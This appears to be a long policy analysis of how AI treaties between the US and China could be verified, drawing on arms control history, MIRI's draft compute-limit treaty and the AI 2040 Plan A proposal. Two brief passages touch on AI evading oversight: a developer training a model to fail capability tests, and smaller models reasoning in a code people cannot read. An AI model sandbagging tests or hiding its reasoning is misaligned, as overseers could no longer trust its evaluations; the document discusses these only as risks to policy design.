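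On this view, fewer weapons are not always better. A missile on a submarine is hard to find, so its owner can afford to wait in a crisis, while the owner of a missile in a known silo may feel it must fire before the enemy destroys the missile. By the same standard, a limit on training runs would be worth having if it made each government less afraid that the other would secretly race ahead, even if the permitted runs were still very large.

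### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Arms control is uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or about 2.2% of global output. Two rivals could keep the same balance of power while spending less if both armed less. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. A state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman think states often refuse because inspections would reveal too much to the other side.

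In one model, state B may secretly build a weapon. State A watches B and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself. In each period, A offers terms, and B decides whether to admit inspectors and then whether to work on the weapon. The work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. Under a deal, B gets better terms in return for not arming and loses them if A catches it cheating.

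Let G be what the deal saves both sides by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, which is the most that A can offer B as a reward. Let M be how much more B would get with the weapon than after being caught. Leaving out the small discount for one period's delay, B complies if

G × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λM − k.

The right side is what B expects to gain from one period of cheating. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because the weapon works and A learns of it or because the work fails and A detects it.

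Suppose what the two states dispute is worth 100. A conflict today would leave A with 55 and B with 40 and destroy the other 5, so G is 5. With the weapon, B would expect 60 from a conflict instead of 40, so M is 20. A month of secret work uses up 0.5 and has a 10% chance of success. B's expected gain from a month of cheating is then 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 = 1.5, and A needs at least a 22% chance of catching the work each month to deter B. If the work had a 20% chance of success each month, A would need at least a 62.5% chance of catching it.

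If satellites and spies give A that chance, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and they may also learn where B's air defences are weak or which of its officers might join a coup. B can always expel them and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 − 0.5 = 41.5 to B, so a deal B would accept leaves at most 58.5 for A. If A's new knowledge lets it expect more than 58.5 from a conflict, it would rather attack than keep any such deal.

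To model the transparency-security tradeoff, suppose that every ten percentage points of detection also give A secrets worth one point in a conflict, at B's expense. A deal then works only if the monthly chance of detection is between 29% and 35%. The minimum is higher than 22% because A's temptation to attack reduces what it can credibly promise B. If the secrets are worth two points, no level of inspection works, because anything thorough enough to reassure A is too dangerous for B.

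If A would learn of cheating at once, the model always allows a deal, however tempting the weapon is, because A could respond just as it would have with no deal and so loses nothing by agreeing. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm. A mutual limit on training runs may still be riskier, even with immediate detection, because a leader that has cancelled its own runs and lost some of its researchers could respond more slowly than one that never stopped.

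The severity of the tradeoff depends on what the agreement limits and what else is nearby. The plants that make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, are large, few and slow. Turning that material into warheads takes little time and space, could happen at many military bases, and looks much like testing ordinary explosives. Inspectors therefore need to see far less to verify a ban on making the material than a ban on building warheads.

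### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and in 2003 the US invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hidden weapons. The US was encouraging plots against him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, and the office responsible for hiding the programmes also ran his personal security. To prove that he had no weapons, he would have had to reveal how his bodyguards worked to a government that wanted him overthrown. Recordings of his meetings show senior officials discussing this danger. American leaders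 mostly took his refusals as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this tradeoff Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection, and the war would not have happened. That seems too confident, because it assumes that the US would have left a disarmed Saddam in power and that inspectors could have proved he was disarmed. The main evidence for the second assumption is the Iraq Survey Group, which established the truth but worked in a country that the US had already occupied.

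Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of one soon enough from spies or the press. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft. France wanted inspectors because it feared German rearmament. Britain refused because inspectors would have found that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France was relying on a British promise to defend it against Germany, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about what would follow if others saw the "bareness of the cupboard".

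Cold War talks about freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964. By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced SALT I in 1972, satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were carried on vehicles that could move at night. The US first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth technology. The two sides agreed only after the US suggested monitoring a single missile factory, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

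Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The tradeoff probably caused only part of this spending, because some of the negotiations would probably have failed for other reasons.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, or on each side's wish to stay ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks would have fewer objections if inspections could be thorough, and that even a state seeking superiority should want to achieve it at the lowest cost. Their account of the missile ban weakens the first reply, because Soviet generals had been able to obstruct an agreement by exaggerating what inspectors would learn. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspectors after deciding that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

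The second reply fits poorly with American planning for START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, sent President Bush a staff paper with his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1989). According to this paper, the US wanted to count bombers leniently partly because it was ahead in bombers, and to protect weapons it valued, it had proposed some limits that nobody could verify. The limits the US favoured evidently depended on more than ease of checking. In talks on AI, each government is likewise likely to propose counting whatever the other has more of.

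### Four agreements compared

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What cheating could gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Tonnage and guns of battleships and other large warships | Spies, diplomats and the press | Somewhat stronger ships, or an extra battleship after years of work | Battleship building slowed until Japan left at the end of 1936, but rivalry moved to cruisers |
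| SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile launchers, and defences against missiles | Satellites and other sensors | A few more launchers among well over a thousand, or a head start on a national defence | Launcher limits largely held while warheads multiplied, and the Soviets built an illegal radar |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | Mobile missiles that could strike with little warning | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the US later accused Russia of deploying a banned one and left in 2019 |
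| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | A weapon that the other side had given up | A large Soviet programme continued in secret |

While the naval treaty was in force, nobody secretly built an extra battleship, but Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than it allowed. British officials had considered small excesses unimportant and large ones easy to notice, but they were too optimistic about the large ones. After leaving the treaty, Japan built the *Yamato* behind screens. The ship was almost twice the old limit of 35,000 tons, and American intelligence badly underestimated its size. Foreigners could know that a ship was being built and still be wrong about what it was, and satellite photographs leave similar doubt about a data centre.

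SALT I froze the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes), though each side feared the other's warheads. The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed this choice partly to limits on what the US could monitor. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. Developers could respond similarly to a compute threshold by improving their training methods, which the threshold doesn't count. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were meant to see. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI points out that such a promise may not protect a new kind of sensor if one party refuses to recognise it as a legitimate means of checking compliance.

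The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles, because a state with good defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. It allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edges, facing outward, since a radar further inland could help run a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted an unfinished radar deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, early enough for the US to object before it was completed. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a discussion late in the Reagan presidency records officials advising that turning the radar over to scientists would not be enough. The US said it would not sign START until the Soviets had dealt with the violation, which they admitted in 1989. An article in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and this case supports the point, since the treaty stayed in force for another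 12 years or so.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, 13 years after they began. In 2014 the US publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspectors might have missed such a test even if inspections had continued, because they had access only to sites that the parties had declared. Their access also depended on the host's continued consent. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a successor to START, a year after invading Ukraine. Satellites can still collect evidence after a country stops allowing inspections.

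The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

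Inspections would have been a difficult remedy, because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a foreign inspector might leave with a drug company's secrets. The US gave similar reasons in 2001 when it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. Of the four agreements, this is the most worrying precedent for AI, because the banned work used ordinary civilian equipment and satellites had done little to reveal it.

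### Which cheating would matter

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, or collecting information about what a state is doing, from verification, or judging whether it is keeping the agreement. Scowcroft's staff thought the US was setting too high a standard for START by trying to detect virtually any cheating. They suggested trying instead to detect cheating large enough to change the military balance, early enough to respond. An official using this standard would have to estimate how much the US could see, how much a violation would matter, and how long an effective response would take.

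In the staff paper's example, an extra 500 weapons on one side probably makes little difference if each side has 10,000, but if each has 1,000, it gives the cheater 50% more than its rival. Deep cuts therefore make verification harder. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* used the same reasoning to conclude that both countries would keep so many weapons under START that only large-scale cheating would matter, and that the US would easily detect it.

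The value of each hidden item also matters. Some officials wanted to allow mobile missiles only if they carried a single warhead, since a hidden missile with ten warheads would add ten to the Soviet total. The missiles were mobile so that they could survive an attack, but whatever made them easier for inspectors to find also made them easier to destroy.

Inspection rights applied to both sides. If Americans could visit any suspicious building in the Soviet Union, Soviet inspectors could ask to see CIA headquarters or the plant that built the B-2 stealth bomber. The US would also have to grant the Soviets every exemption it wanted for itself.

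Scowcroft's staff expected their standard to be hard to defend in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had found it very difficult to say how much cheating would be dangerous. Senators who demanded near-perfect verification could also vote with those who thought it too expensive and those who opposed all arms control. The final treaty still had demanding verification rules. FAS's *START* (1991) lists twelve types of on-site inspection and exhibition, continuous monitoring of the plants that assembled mobile missiles, and a ban on withholding telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The US and Russia had made the required cuts by the end of 2001.

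### How training runs differ from ships and missiles

A large data centre is easier to find than a missile on a truck, because its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. Counting mobile missiles can defeat their purpose by revealing where they are, but a data centre is useful even if everyone knows its location, at least until governments start to fear attacks on data centres. But a training limit restricts what chips compute, and the same chips can also do permitted work, so finding a data centre doesn't show whether it is complying. INF inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can be sure that a developer has deleted every copy.

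This makes AI more like interwar aviation than like battleships. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of those vehicles. The nearest equivalent for AI is a ban on all very large clusters of chips, whatever their use, which would also end the services they provide. The comparison with fissile material suggests something less drastic. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so it may be easier to count the chips as they leave than to find out later what each one is computing, though someone would still have to account for the millions already sold.

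Training also leaves less time to respond. The *Yamato* took about four years to build, whereas the fastest frontier data centre that Finke found took about four months, and a state that already has the chips need not build anything. What counts as a dangerous violation also changes, because better training methods can make a limit too loose even if everybody obeys it. According to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Mauricio Baker draws lessons for AI treaties from nuclear verification, stressing quick detection and updating the rules as technology changes. Gan adds that the time available to answer a secret advance shrinks during a pause as both countries accumulate chips.

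Private ownership has mixed effects. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms run the sites and a free press already reports on the country. American data centres seem to fit this description. However, the computers to be inspected also hold the training methods and trained models, which are what a rival would most like to steal. Better instruments may not help, because a device that reveals what a chip is computing might also reveal how a model works. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that a technology can improve both monitoring and espionage, and so make an agreement no easier to reach.

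American sceptics used to complain, as in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, that their own country was open and easy to check while the Soviet Union was closed. The imbalance is less clear with AI, since outsiders know more about Chinese training runs than about American ones. A private company might also exceed the limit without telling its own government, a risk that interwar navies did not pose. But these companies employ many people who could report a violation, and in the past defectors exposed the scale of the Soviet germ programme and most of Iraq's.

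The largest difference between nuclear arms and AI may be how much a small lead is worth. A few hundred hidden warheads would hardly have changed what either superpower dared to do. If superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, a single hidden training run could secure it, so a government would have to catch every serious attempt. Scowcroft's staff doubted that anyone could meet such a standard even for missiles. If AI improves gradually, a run somewhat above the limit gives a lead of a few months, and a government can tolerate imperfect monitoring.

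The level at which negotiators set a limit affects how much monitoring it needs. A lower limit on warheads makes each hidden warhead matter more, and Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. With training runs, a lower limit could make monitoring easier if the danger begins only at some high level of capability. A cheater would then have to exceed the limit many times over before the violation became dangerous, and a run that large is harder to hide. This would not reassure a government that fears any lead at all, and it is hard to choose how far below the dangerous level to set the limit because nobody knows where that level is.

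## Setting the limit and sharing the burden

Since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, negotiators have to limit something they can define and leave a margin for error. They could cap the compute in each run, the number of chips, what models can do, the research behind them, or the overall speed of progress. Their choice affects how easily an honest government can tell whether it is complying and which country gives up more.

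In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the articles of a treaty that would halt the progress of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would cap training runs, put chips under supervision and ban some research. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

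*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a looser deal called Plan A. AI would keep improving under a ceiling that the US and China raise together, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of 2030.

### The numbers in MIRI's draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and can do smaller runs without telling the authorities. To get permission, a developer submits its code, data and an estimate of total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. If the model starts to show worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body can order a pause.

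"Training run" here includes training by trial and feedback, so a developer can't avoid the limit by moving compute out of the initial fitting to text. Operations in less precise arithmetic count in full, even though chips do them faster. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the public can download many of them. Because no treaty can recall those copies, the draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

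Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute and 2025 methods to be safe, and because it leaves some room for methods to improve. The limit is severe, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4 is 500 times the limit. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Requiring approval for training runs between the two thresholds also lets inspectors regularly see how fast training methods are improving.

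The chip rules support these thresholds. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Running at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do a small legal run, but an illegal one would take years.

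Companies would keep their chips and could still sell the services of existing models. Factories could continue making chips under supervision, though the two governments could cap annual output so that neither stockpiles chips for a quick exit. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer in one respect, since a country might then need a decade or more to break out. The proposal doesn't call for this because it wasn't judged clearly worth losing everything the chips can do.

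The research rules forbid work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on single applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial robots, stays legal. The authors dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since AI could still improve through better methods if only compute were capped.

### What counts as a violation

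| What the treaty limits | What counts as a violation | Can an honest government know that it complies? | What a violator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per run | A run above the threshold | Mostly, because developers can estimate compute beforehand | A stronger model, depending on how far the run exceeds the threshold |
| Total chips | Undeclared chips, or more than the allowance | For large sites, but not for scattered chips | Capacity for many forbidden runs |
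| Capability | A model that can do more than the ceiling allows | Only during or after training, and only as well as tests can tell | The forbidden ability itself |
| Research | Work on a forbidden method | Hardly, because a few people can do it unnoticed | A method that makes every legal chip more productive |
| Pace | Progress faster than the agreed rate | Only in hindsight | A lead over the other side, measured in time |

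A limit on compute per run comes closest to a bright line. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which barred the US and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. A number leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". The parties could still argue over, for instance, whether ten successive rounds of further training, each just under 10²³ FLOP, are ten legal runs or one illegal run.

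Small groups of chips are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to locate and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become difficult below 100. Plan A's designers are more confident. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, they estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They also calculate that a state would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%.

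A 1.5% margin of error may be good enough for Plan A, but it is too large for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If China held 8% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, it could hide 18,000 chips within that margin. At half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips would pass the limit in about 16 hours. If the US held 80%, it could hide 180,000 chips, so the same margin would worry China more than the US.

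Plan A might eventually have to cover ordinary consumer hardware too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of that hardware were on track to roughly double, the plan might require tradable quotas or chips redesigned to be useless for training AI.

Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on capability because it targets the danger directly. They settled for a limit on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. An honest developer might exceed a capability limit by accident, and a rival government would have trouble telling the accident from cheating. Testing the model at intervals during training would reduce this risk, provided the tests are good and the developer hasn't trained the model to fail them.

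Research is the hardest of the five to define. A better way of training a model to discover drugs may work just as well for a general-purpose model, and whoever found it might not realise they had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues are reassured by the small number of people involved. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a government that wanted to cheat could train new researchers whom nobody was monitoring.

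Plan A also limits the pace of progress. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, lists the plan's first principle as a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Such a ban needs a way to measure progress, and ordinary test scores would be a poor measure because equal gains in points don't necessarily mean equal gains in danger. A lucky discovery could also put a country that had been complying in breach overnight.

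### How a fixed limit loosens

A treaty with a fixed FLOP limit can still permit stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If efficiency improves at that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after two years, permit models that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty was signed, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. After four years, it would permit models that would have taken 81 times the limit, or 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5.

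If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a limit of L permits after t years what a limit of L × gᵗ permitted at first. To keep the original restriction, the two governments would have to lower the limit to L/gᵗ, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years if efficiency triples each year. The chip rule loosens in the same way. After four years, the 16 unsupervised H100s that once needed two years to train a model at the limit could train an equally capable one in nine days. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they don't think governments should monitor them.

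The threefold rate may be too high if nobody can do larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was equivalent to about six times as much compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as much in runs of 10¹⁷. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas therefore comes from one old idea that helps more as runs get bigger, and a cap would stop that part. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that another celebrated advance, mixture-of-experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, brought only a twofold gain, or perhaps threefold. If efficiency grew by only 50% a year under a cap, the limit would take more than five years to loosen by a factor of nine.

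The limit may also erode faster than average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another invention like it could make the limit too loose before anyone could react. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing time for each question. A limit on training doesn't count that extra computing, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that it could undermine rules based on training compute.

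MIRI's research ban is meant to keep g close to 1. If it only partly succeeds, the US and China will have to revise the limit, and they may not agree on how much. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. Either country can restore the old threshold by withholding its consent, even though that threshold becomes more permissive every year.

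A state with unusually good training methods gets the most out of each legal run, so it might claim that progress had been slow. The best evidence against that claim would be in its own companies' files. Its rival would have a reason to exaggerate the progress. Inspections of runs in the approval band would give both governments some independent evidence, but a developer could keep its best methods out of those runs.

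The treaty could instead lower the limit by two thirds every year unless both governments agreed to stop. The veto would then favour whichever government wanted stricter rules. But if efficiency was growing by only 50% a year, this would halve what developers could legally do each year, and they would lobby against it. The governments would also find it hard to agree on the right rate at the start, because estimates of efficiency growth differ so widely.

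### Plan A's moving ceiling

A ceiling on capability doesn't loosen in this way, because a better method only lets developers reach the ceiling with less compute. Plan A begins much like MIRI's draft. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the countries declare their computing infrastructure, temporarily pause all new training runs, and resume training after a long negotiation. From then on, frontier companies must publish their algorithms.

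*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban the most dangerous research directions, and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind each ban. By contrast, MIRI's draft forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research.

Publishing new methods reduces the advantage that one side can gain from a secret one, because both sides know most of the same methods. But it also creates a stock of known techniques that nobody is allowed to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a defector could adopt all of them almost immediately. Secrecy keeps this stock smaller, but a defector then has its new methods to itself.

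In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader preferred to let American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories while keeping discoveries from everyone else. Another replied that if the laboratories found an extremely efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret.

Chips accumulate under Plan A as well. Forethought estimates that the world's stock would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Four tenfold increases would make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster by 2040, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could finish in about 14 hours. The reward for cheating would therefore grow throughout the treaty as the time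 to respond shrank.

Forethought leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chip factories and slow, supervised progress in software. The drawback is that adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software. A large model can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller one might need an internal code that they can't. Better software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it thinks governments should start with the one that is easier to undo. Governments that hold back on chips can build more later, but those that build too many would have to destroy property worth a fortune, which they would be very reluctant to do.

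This argument is persuasive about the treaty's stability, but it is a weaker guide to what the two governments would sign, because a ban on new chips would also preserve the current division of chips between them.

### Who gains from an equal ceiling

Rules that are the same for everyone can still favour one side. Under MIRI's draft, American companies could keep selling models trained with hundreds of times the legal limit, while Chinese companies could not train anything to match them. If the research ban worked, this advantage would last as long as the treaty. If the ban failed and efficiency kept tripling each year, then in a little under six years a new Chinese model trained at the limit would match a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4. China therefore has more reason than the US to resent or evade the research ban.

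Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The US would give up its much larger stock of chips, which it could otherwise use to extend that lead. An American official could reasonably see this as a large sacrifice, while a Chinese official could just as reasonably see the treaty as freezing China in second place.

Plan A is more favorable to the country that is behind. By Forethought's account, the US share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. The US goes from having ten times as much compute as China to less than twice as much, and because algorithms are public, China catches up on methods too. Astral Codex Ten lists this among China's reasons to sign, since a country that is losing a race would welcome a deal that keeps the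 two sides level.

If the deal later collapsed, however, China would restart the race in a much stronger position. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, but less serious than the danger of losing control of AI. How much the US gives up by publishing its methods is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances by one country soon reach the other through ordinary diffusion or theft. If so, most of what the US gives up comes from the change in chip shares.

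The earlier bargaining example gives a rough test of these divisions. With a 70% chance of winning the race and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the US would accept any share of the prize above 58%, and China would let it have up to 78%. If influence were proportional to compute, the shares before the deal would give the US 91% of the two countries' total (80/88), so China would rather race. An even split would give the US 50%, so the US would rather race. Plan A's division would give the US 64% (35/55), which both would accept. Compute is a crude measure of influence, and the odds are invented. Still, if the race is dangerous enough, a deal that looks like a large American concession can be better for the US than racing.

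The burden also depends on how much each economy needs AI, even when countries face the same risk. In Plan A, each country would have the means to destroy most of the other's data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that China might gain from destroying everyone's chips if its economy relied on them less than America's did.

### Holding out for better terms

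Two governments can prefer several different treaties to a race and still spend years arguing over which to sign. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides the problem into two stages. The states first bargain over the terms, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. Once they agree, they face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the threat of retaliation has to deter cheating. If they care a lot about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a cheater loses more, but harder to reach, because better terms are worth more if they will last.

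The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma illustrate both effects. Cheating on a rival that complies is worth 12 a year and racing is worth 1. Suppose there are two possible treaties, one favouring each state, and that the favoured state gets 10 a year and the other 7. By the condition for repeated dealings, the state with the worse terms will comply if its discount factor δ is at least (12 − 7)/(12 − 1), or about 0.45.

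If a state accepts the worse terms now, it gets 7/(1 − δ) in total. If it holds out for a year, it gets 1 in that year. By the following year its rival has given in with probability q, which brings 10 a year from then on. Otherwise it gives in itself and gets 7. Holding out pays if

1 + δ(7 + 3q)/(1 − δ) > 7/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

q > 2(1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.6, the right-hand side is more than 1, so holding out is never worthwhile and the states could sign and keep either treaty. At δ = 0.9, a 22% chance that the rival will give in is enough to make a state hold out, and at δ = 0.98, the chance need only be about 4%. A government that expects an AI treaty to shape the next fifty years may therefore haggle for a long time over a slightly larger allowance of chips, even if it intends to keep its word.

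Danger during the delay weakens the incentive to hold out. If each year of racing carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, a state with δ = 0.9 needs a 51% chance that its rival will give in, instead of 22%, for holding out to be worthwhile. But the danger will influence a government only if it believes the danger is real. A government that doesn't can wait more comfortably and may get better terms, so the side that worries most about AI is likely to concede most to get a treaty.

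The two governments could agree to renegotiate their allowances after a few years. Each would then have less reason to hold out for better terms, because the first ones would not be permanent. But if they expected the next negotiation to start afresh, they would also have less to lose by cheating shortly before it.

### Trades, and which of them can be undone

The US could compensate China for accepting a ceiling, or China could compensate the US for letting China catch up. Whichever country pays first will want to know what it can recover if the other breaks the deal.

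| Concession | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|
| Renting out computing power in its own data centres | Yes, within hours |
| Access to its models over the internet | Yes, though the other side may already have trained on the answers |
| Money or a share of profits | Future payments only |
| Chips | No, but they are useful for only a few years |
| Chipmaking machines | No, and they can turn out chips for many years |
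| Training methods, or copies of models | No |
| A larger training allowance | For future runs only, because models already trained remain |

MIRI's draft treaty would normally allow members to sell each other AI chips, but selling the machines that make them would require the consent of both the US and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry with foreign equipment, and then leave. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines, which gives them a reason to join.

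The US can cut off rented computing as soon as it suspects cheating, so renting seems the safest thing for it to offer, but China may not value the offer much for the same reason. If China dismantled a data centre in exchange for rented capacity and a new American president then ended the rental, China would have lost both. A commitment problem would therefore remain, because China would have to trust the US to keep providing the service.

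It helps if both concessions take about equally long to undo. Each month, the US could rent computing capacity to China in exchange for China holding off from large training runs that month. If either side stopped, the other would have lost about a month. Training methods and chipmaking machines can't be provided a month at a time, so the US would be wise to keep them out of an early deal, even though they are probably what China wants most.

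Unequal limits are another way to compensate a state for signing. The US might keep a larger allowance of chips in recognition of its lead, or China might get a faster-growing one so that it catches up on a fixed schedule. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain or the US. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in the 1930s Japan demanded equality and left when it didn't get it. A ratio based on strength at the time of signing is likely to cause the same trouble once the weaker state has grown. Raising the weaker state's allowance on a fixed schedule would deal with that grievance, but the stronger state would have to agree in advance to its own relative decline.

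## Verifying compliance without exposing secrets

A schedule of chip allowances is useless if neither country can count the other's chips or find out what those chips are computing. But an inspector who can do both may also learn which sites to target with missiles or how to train a better model. Coe and Vaynman blame this tradeoff for many failed arms talks, and much of the research on verifying AI agreements tries to reduce it.

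*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) adapts a scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors have to confirm that declared training runs happened as described and obeyed the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared runs in known data centres and undeclared clusters of chips elsewhere. A careful cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch a hidden run in a known data centre 95% of the time but find a secret data centre only 30% of the time, the cheat will use a secret data centre and have about a 30% chance of being caught.

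### Declaring chips and sites

An inspection starts from a list of each country's AI chips, with their serial numbers, owners and locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that governments report this information themselves. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing, checking 60 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Cameras could show whether chips leave between visits. None of this needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry could be running within a year.

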